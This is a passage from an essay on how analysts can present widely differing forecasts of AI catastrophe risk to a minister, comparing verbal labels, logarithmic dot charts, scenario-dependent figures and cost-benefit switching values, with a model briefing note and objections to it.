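A bare range, "0.12% to 20%", at least shows the disagreement. A minister would probably conclude either that nobody knows anything or that the end she already favoured is about right. Dieckmann and colleagues found the second reaction among lay readers, whose worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought likely. If the minister instead assumes the truth is near the middle, she will arrive at about 10%, more than three times the AI experts' median.

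The policymaker may also mistake the ends of the range for limits. Each end is one group's median answer, so half of that group's members gave an answer at or beyond it.

Describing the estimates in words hides most of the disagreement between them. On the British intelligence yardstick, the three lower estimates are all a "remote chance" and the highest is "highly unlikely". The two terms sound similar, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 170. A minister who knows the yardstick would probably decide that the matter can wait. One who doesn't might take the terms to mean almost any figure, since even EPA's science advisers differed by four orders of magnitude about what "likely" meant.

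The British government's own labels also conflict. The register lists the pandemic's 5–25% likelihood as "High", but an intelligence analyst would call a 15% chance "highly unlikely". Both labels make sense in their own setting, because 15% is high for a national disaster and low for an event an analyst has to predict. But a minister who reads both documents could place the worried forecasters' 20% at the top of one scale and near the bottom of the other.

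The Institute of Medicine mentions the argument that vague words may lead a group to consider a wider variety of actions. That might be useful when officials first discuss a problem, but it is less useful to a minister who has to decide whether to fund a particular programme.

### Dots on a logarithmic axis

An analyst can avoid averaging by plotting a dot for each group. On a 15-centimetre linear axis from 0% to 20%, the dots for the sceptics and the superforecasters would be 2 millimetres apart and almost touching zero. A logarithmic axis separates them, but a minister would then see four dots spread fairly evenly around 1%. She would probably conclude that opinion is evenly divided and that 1% is a sensible compromise.

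The spacing on a logarithmic axis misleads her because 0.01% and 0.1% are as far apart as 1% and 10%. The first step adds 0.09 percentage points of risk and the second adds 9, which is 100 times as much. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the first step adds $90 billion to the expected loss and the second adds $9 trillion.

The same thing happens with the four groups. The gap between the AI experts (3%) and the worried forecasters (20%) looks slightly smaller than the gap between the superforecasters (0.38%) and the AI experts, although it is more than six times as large in percentage points. For a minister who cares about expected losses, whether the worried group is right matters far more than anything else on the chart.

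At the Paris climate conference, showing a dot for every model brought some people's beliefs closer to the forecasts than a plain box did, which supports using dots. However, the axis there was in degrees, and the dots all came from models forecasting the same quantity. Four identical dots for four groups also don't show that two of the groups had eleven members each. The analyst can print the group sizes beside the dots. She can correct for the axis's spacing by adding a second scale below it that converts the percentages into money or lives, since those figures grow tenfold with each step.

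### Figures that depend on an open question

Another approach is to give a separate estimate for each scenario, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel of AI experts did. The panel's median chance that AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period before 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A minister given both figures would probably ask her advisers how fast they expect AI to progress, which is a better question than which expert to believe. Four of the seven former EPA officials who saw a chart of where the uncertainty came from found it very helpful, which suggests that senior officials want this kind of information.

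The policymaker can't combine the two figures, because the panel did not estimate the probability of rapid progress. A fivefold difference is also far too small to explain the gap between the sceptical and worried forecasters, yet the format suggests that they disagree about the speed of progress. The UN panel's footnote on productivity describes a similar pattern, in which most of the disagreement is within each scenario.

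The camps disagree about how hard it would be to keep control of very capable systems. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5% includes this question as one of its six steps, with a 40% chance that control would be very hard. If he learned that it was, the 40% would become 100% and his total would rise to about 13%. If he learned that it wasn't, his total would fall to zero, because his breakdown has no other route to disaster.

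A minister can learn much more about what to watch from the figures of 13% and zero than from 5%. She could ask what evidence would show which case she is in and whether her government can pay for that evidence. But the figures are one person's guesses, they run only to 2070, and the zero comes from the way he divided up the problem. Somebody could still use a well-controlled system to design a virus, so an analyst who prints such a figure should add "from this cause".

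### The probability at which a measure pays

A minister considering a specific policy may only need to know whether the risk is high enough to justify it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $10 billion programme to make advanced AI safer would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 billion. The programme removes a tenth of that, or $10 billion, which equals its cost. Its expected benefit therefore exceeds its cost if the risk is above 0.1%.

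She can then compare 0.1% with the four estimates. Three are clearly above it, and the sceptics' 0.12% is about level. The difference between 0.12% and 0.1% is too small to matter, since the median of eleven people is the sixth person's answer and could move if one of them changed their mind. The minister would probably conclude that she can approve the programme without deciding who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

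The 0.1% is what the British Treasury's Green Book calls a switching value. Nearly all the former EPA officials seemed more comfortable with a cost per life saved, which they could check themselves, than with net benefits, and this offers some indirect support for using a switching value.

The threshold is only as good as the figures behind it, however, and small changes in the assumptions can move it a long way:

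| Assumption | The measure pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| As stated | 0.1% |
| It cuts the risk by a twentieth | 0.2% |
| It cuts the risk by a hundredth | 1% |
| The loss is 50 years away, discounted at 3% a year | 0.4% |
| The measure costs $500 billion | 5% |
| The loss is eight billion lives at $12 million each | 0.0001% |

If human extinction is valued the way EPA has valued deaths from pollution, as in the last row, almost any programme passes. An analyst can get the answer she wants by choosing the size of the loss, so she should choose it before looking at the estimates and show the minister the results for at least one alternative size.

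The calculation leaves out more than the chance that the programme fails or backfires. A measure that delays AI would also delay any medicines that AI helps to discover, and that harm should be subtracted from the measure's benefit. The government might save more lives by spending the $10 billion on preparing for pandemics. Other countries might relax their own precautions in response. The calculation also omits the value of what the minister could learn by waiting, and the possibility that she may care more about an irreversible loss than its average cost implies.

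The policymaker could also take the comparison as an endorsement of the programme, although none of the forecasters assessed it. A forecaster who put the risk at 20% could still think the programme would achieve nothing.

The $500 billion measure has a threshold of 5%, which only the worried group's estimate exceeds. The measure is worth its cost at the arithmetic mean of 5.9% but far from worth it at the geometric mean of 1.3%, so the choice of average would decide the matter. An analyst can instead tell the minister how much she would have to trust the worried group. The other three medians average 1.2%, and the worried group's is 20%. If she is choosing between those two figures, the combined risk reaches 5% when she gives the worried group about one chance in five of being right. She can make that judgment herself and defend it in public more easily than an average that somebody else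 calculated.

### A model briefing note

The following note applies this to the invented $10 billion programme.

> You are deciding whether to spend $10 billion on making advanced AI safer. On our assumptions, the programme is worth the cost if the chance that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 is above 0.1%. Nobody can measure that chance. In 2022 and 2023, four groups of forecasters gave middle estimates of about 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%, so three are above the threshold and the lowest is level with it. The two groups furthest apart disagree about how hard it would be to control very capable systems, and they expected little of the gap between their estimates to close by 2030. Our weakest figure is our own guess that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth. If it cut the risk by a twentieth, it would still be worth the cost on three of the four estimates.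 A $500 billion measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth the cost only if the chance were above 5%, and only the most worried group's estimate is that high.

A chart under the note has a horizontal logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%. Each group has one dot, labelled with its name, its percentage and how its members came to be in the study. A vertical line at 0.1% is labelled "the $10 billion programme pays to the right of this line", and a fainter line at 5% marks the same threshold for the $500 billion measure. A second scale under the axis shows the programme's expected benefit, which is $1 billion at 0.01%, $10 billion at 0.1%, $100 billion at 1% and $1 trillion at 10%.

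The note begins with the decision because the Institute of Medicine committee's most useful advice was to say how an uncertainty affects the choice. It names the event and the date because the same 2026 panel that put mass death by 2050 at 1% to 5% gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by then. The superforecasters and AI experts estimated only the risk of extinction, which is narrower than the event in the note. Their estimates for that event would have to be at least as high, so the mismatch doesn't weaken the case for the programme.

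The analyst uses percentages because numbers made national security professionals more cautious than words did. The Institute of Medicine also cites research in which people found it easier to compare risks given as percentages or frequencies than as "1 in X", where X changes from one risk to the next. The analyst has rounded 0.12% to "about 0.1%" and 0.38% to "0.4%", since a second digit would suggest that forecasters could distinguish risks that finely.

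The analyst also does the multiplication. In a study described by the Institute of Medicine, only 1 of 24 physicians correctly worked out a screening test's false-positive rate from percentages, while 16 of 24 did so from counts such as 30 in 10,000. Both results suggest that even professionals shouldn't have to combine probabilities in their heads. A minister given the size of the loss, the risk and the programme's effect as three separate percentages might well miscalculate the threshold.

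The note contains no confidence rating, because both intelligence analysts and nonexperts let such ratings shift their idea of the probability. Instead, "Nobody can measure that chance" and the sentence about the weakest figure show how uncertain the estimates are. The note gives the reason for the disagreement so that the minister doesn't have to invent one, such as incompetence, as the insurers who received conflicting advice may have done.

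Dots are safer than bars for the chart because a bar's length on a logarithmic axis depends on where the analyst starts the axis. A density curve would require combining four groups that disagree into a single distribution, and the former EPA officials felt that such curves pulled them toward the middle option. The second scale is meant to keep the spacing from misleading readers, but it is a reasonable guess that has not been tested. If there is room for only the note or the chart, the note should therefore stay.

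### Objections to the note

The note does, to some extent, give guesses the authority of numbers, as Narayanan and Kapoor could object. A threshold of 0.1% looks like something an engineer worked out, and admitting in the next paragraph that nobody can measure the risk may not undo that impression. But without the numbers, the minister would be left relying on headlines. The note also needs only rough estimates, because the two highest could each be ten times too high and still be above the threshold for the $10 billion programme.

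The objection is stronger for the $500 billion measure, because the answer depends on whether one group of eleven people is right. An analyst should not let a minister think that the estimates settle that question. She can see from the note that only one group's figure is high enough, but she would need other reasons, such as evidence about how current systems behave, to act on that figure or dismiss it.

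Another complaint is that the note gives outliers as much prominence as other forecasters. The institute recruited the worried and sceptical forecasters for their views, and a minister could conclude that a quarter of all experts put the risk at 20%. Granger Morgan argues that an elicitation, unlike a poll, should cover every responsible view in a field, including those that few people hold. That justifies including both groups, but the minister could still assume that they are typical, so the chart labels show how each group was recruited. Using each group's median also keeps the most extreme individual estimates off the chart. Adding dots for Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy would stretch the chart from below 0.01% to 99.9%, a range that would mostly reflect who is famous.

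The most practical objection is that a busy reader will remember only "20%". EPA estimated benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion, for example, but its head gave reporters only the $46 billion figure. The note therefore gives the threshold first and then the estimates, starting with the lowest, in the hope that the reader will remember "it pays above 0.1%". Remembering only 20% would do no harm in deciding on the $10 billion programme, because a minister would make the same decision at 0.4%, 3% or 20%. It could do a great deal of harm in a discussion of the $500 billion measure, and the note's last paragraph is meant to prevent that.

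An analyst can easily test whether the note would prevent this misreading. She can give it to two members of the minister's staff for one minute, take it away, and ask what they would tell the minister and what they would advise about each measure. If either answers "experts say 20%", she should rewrite the note before sending it on.
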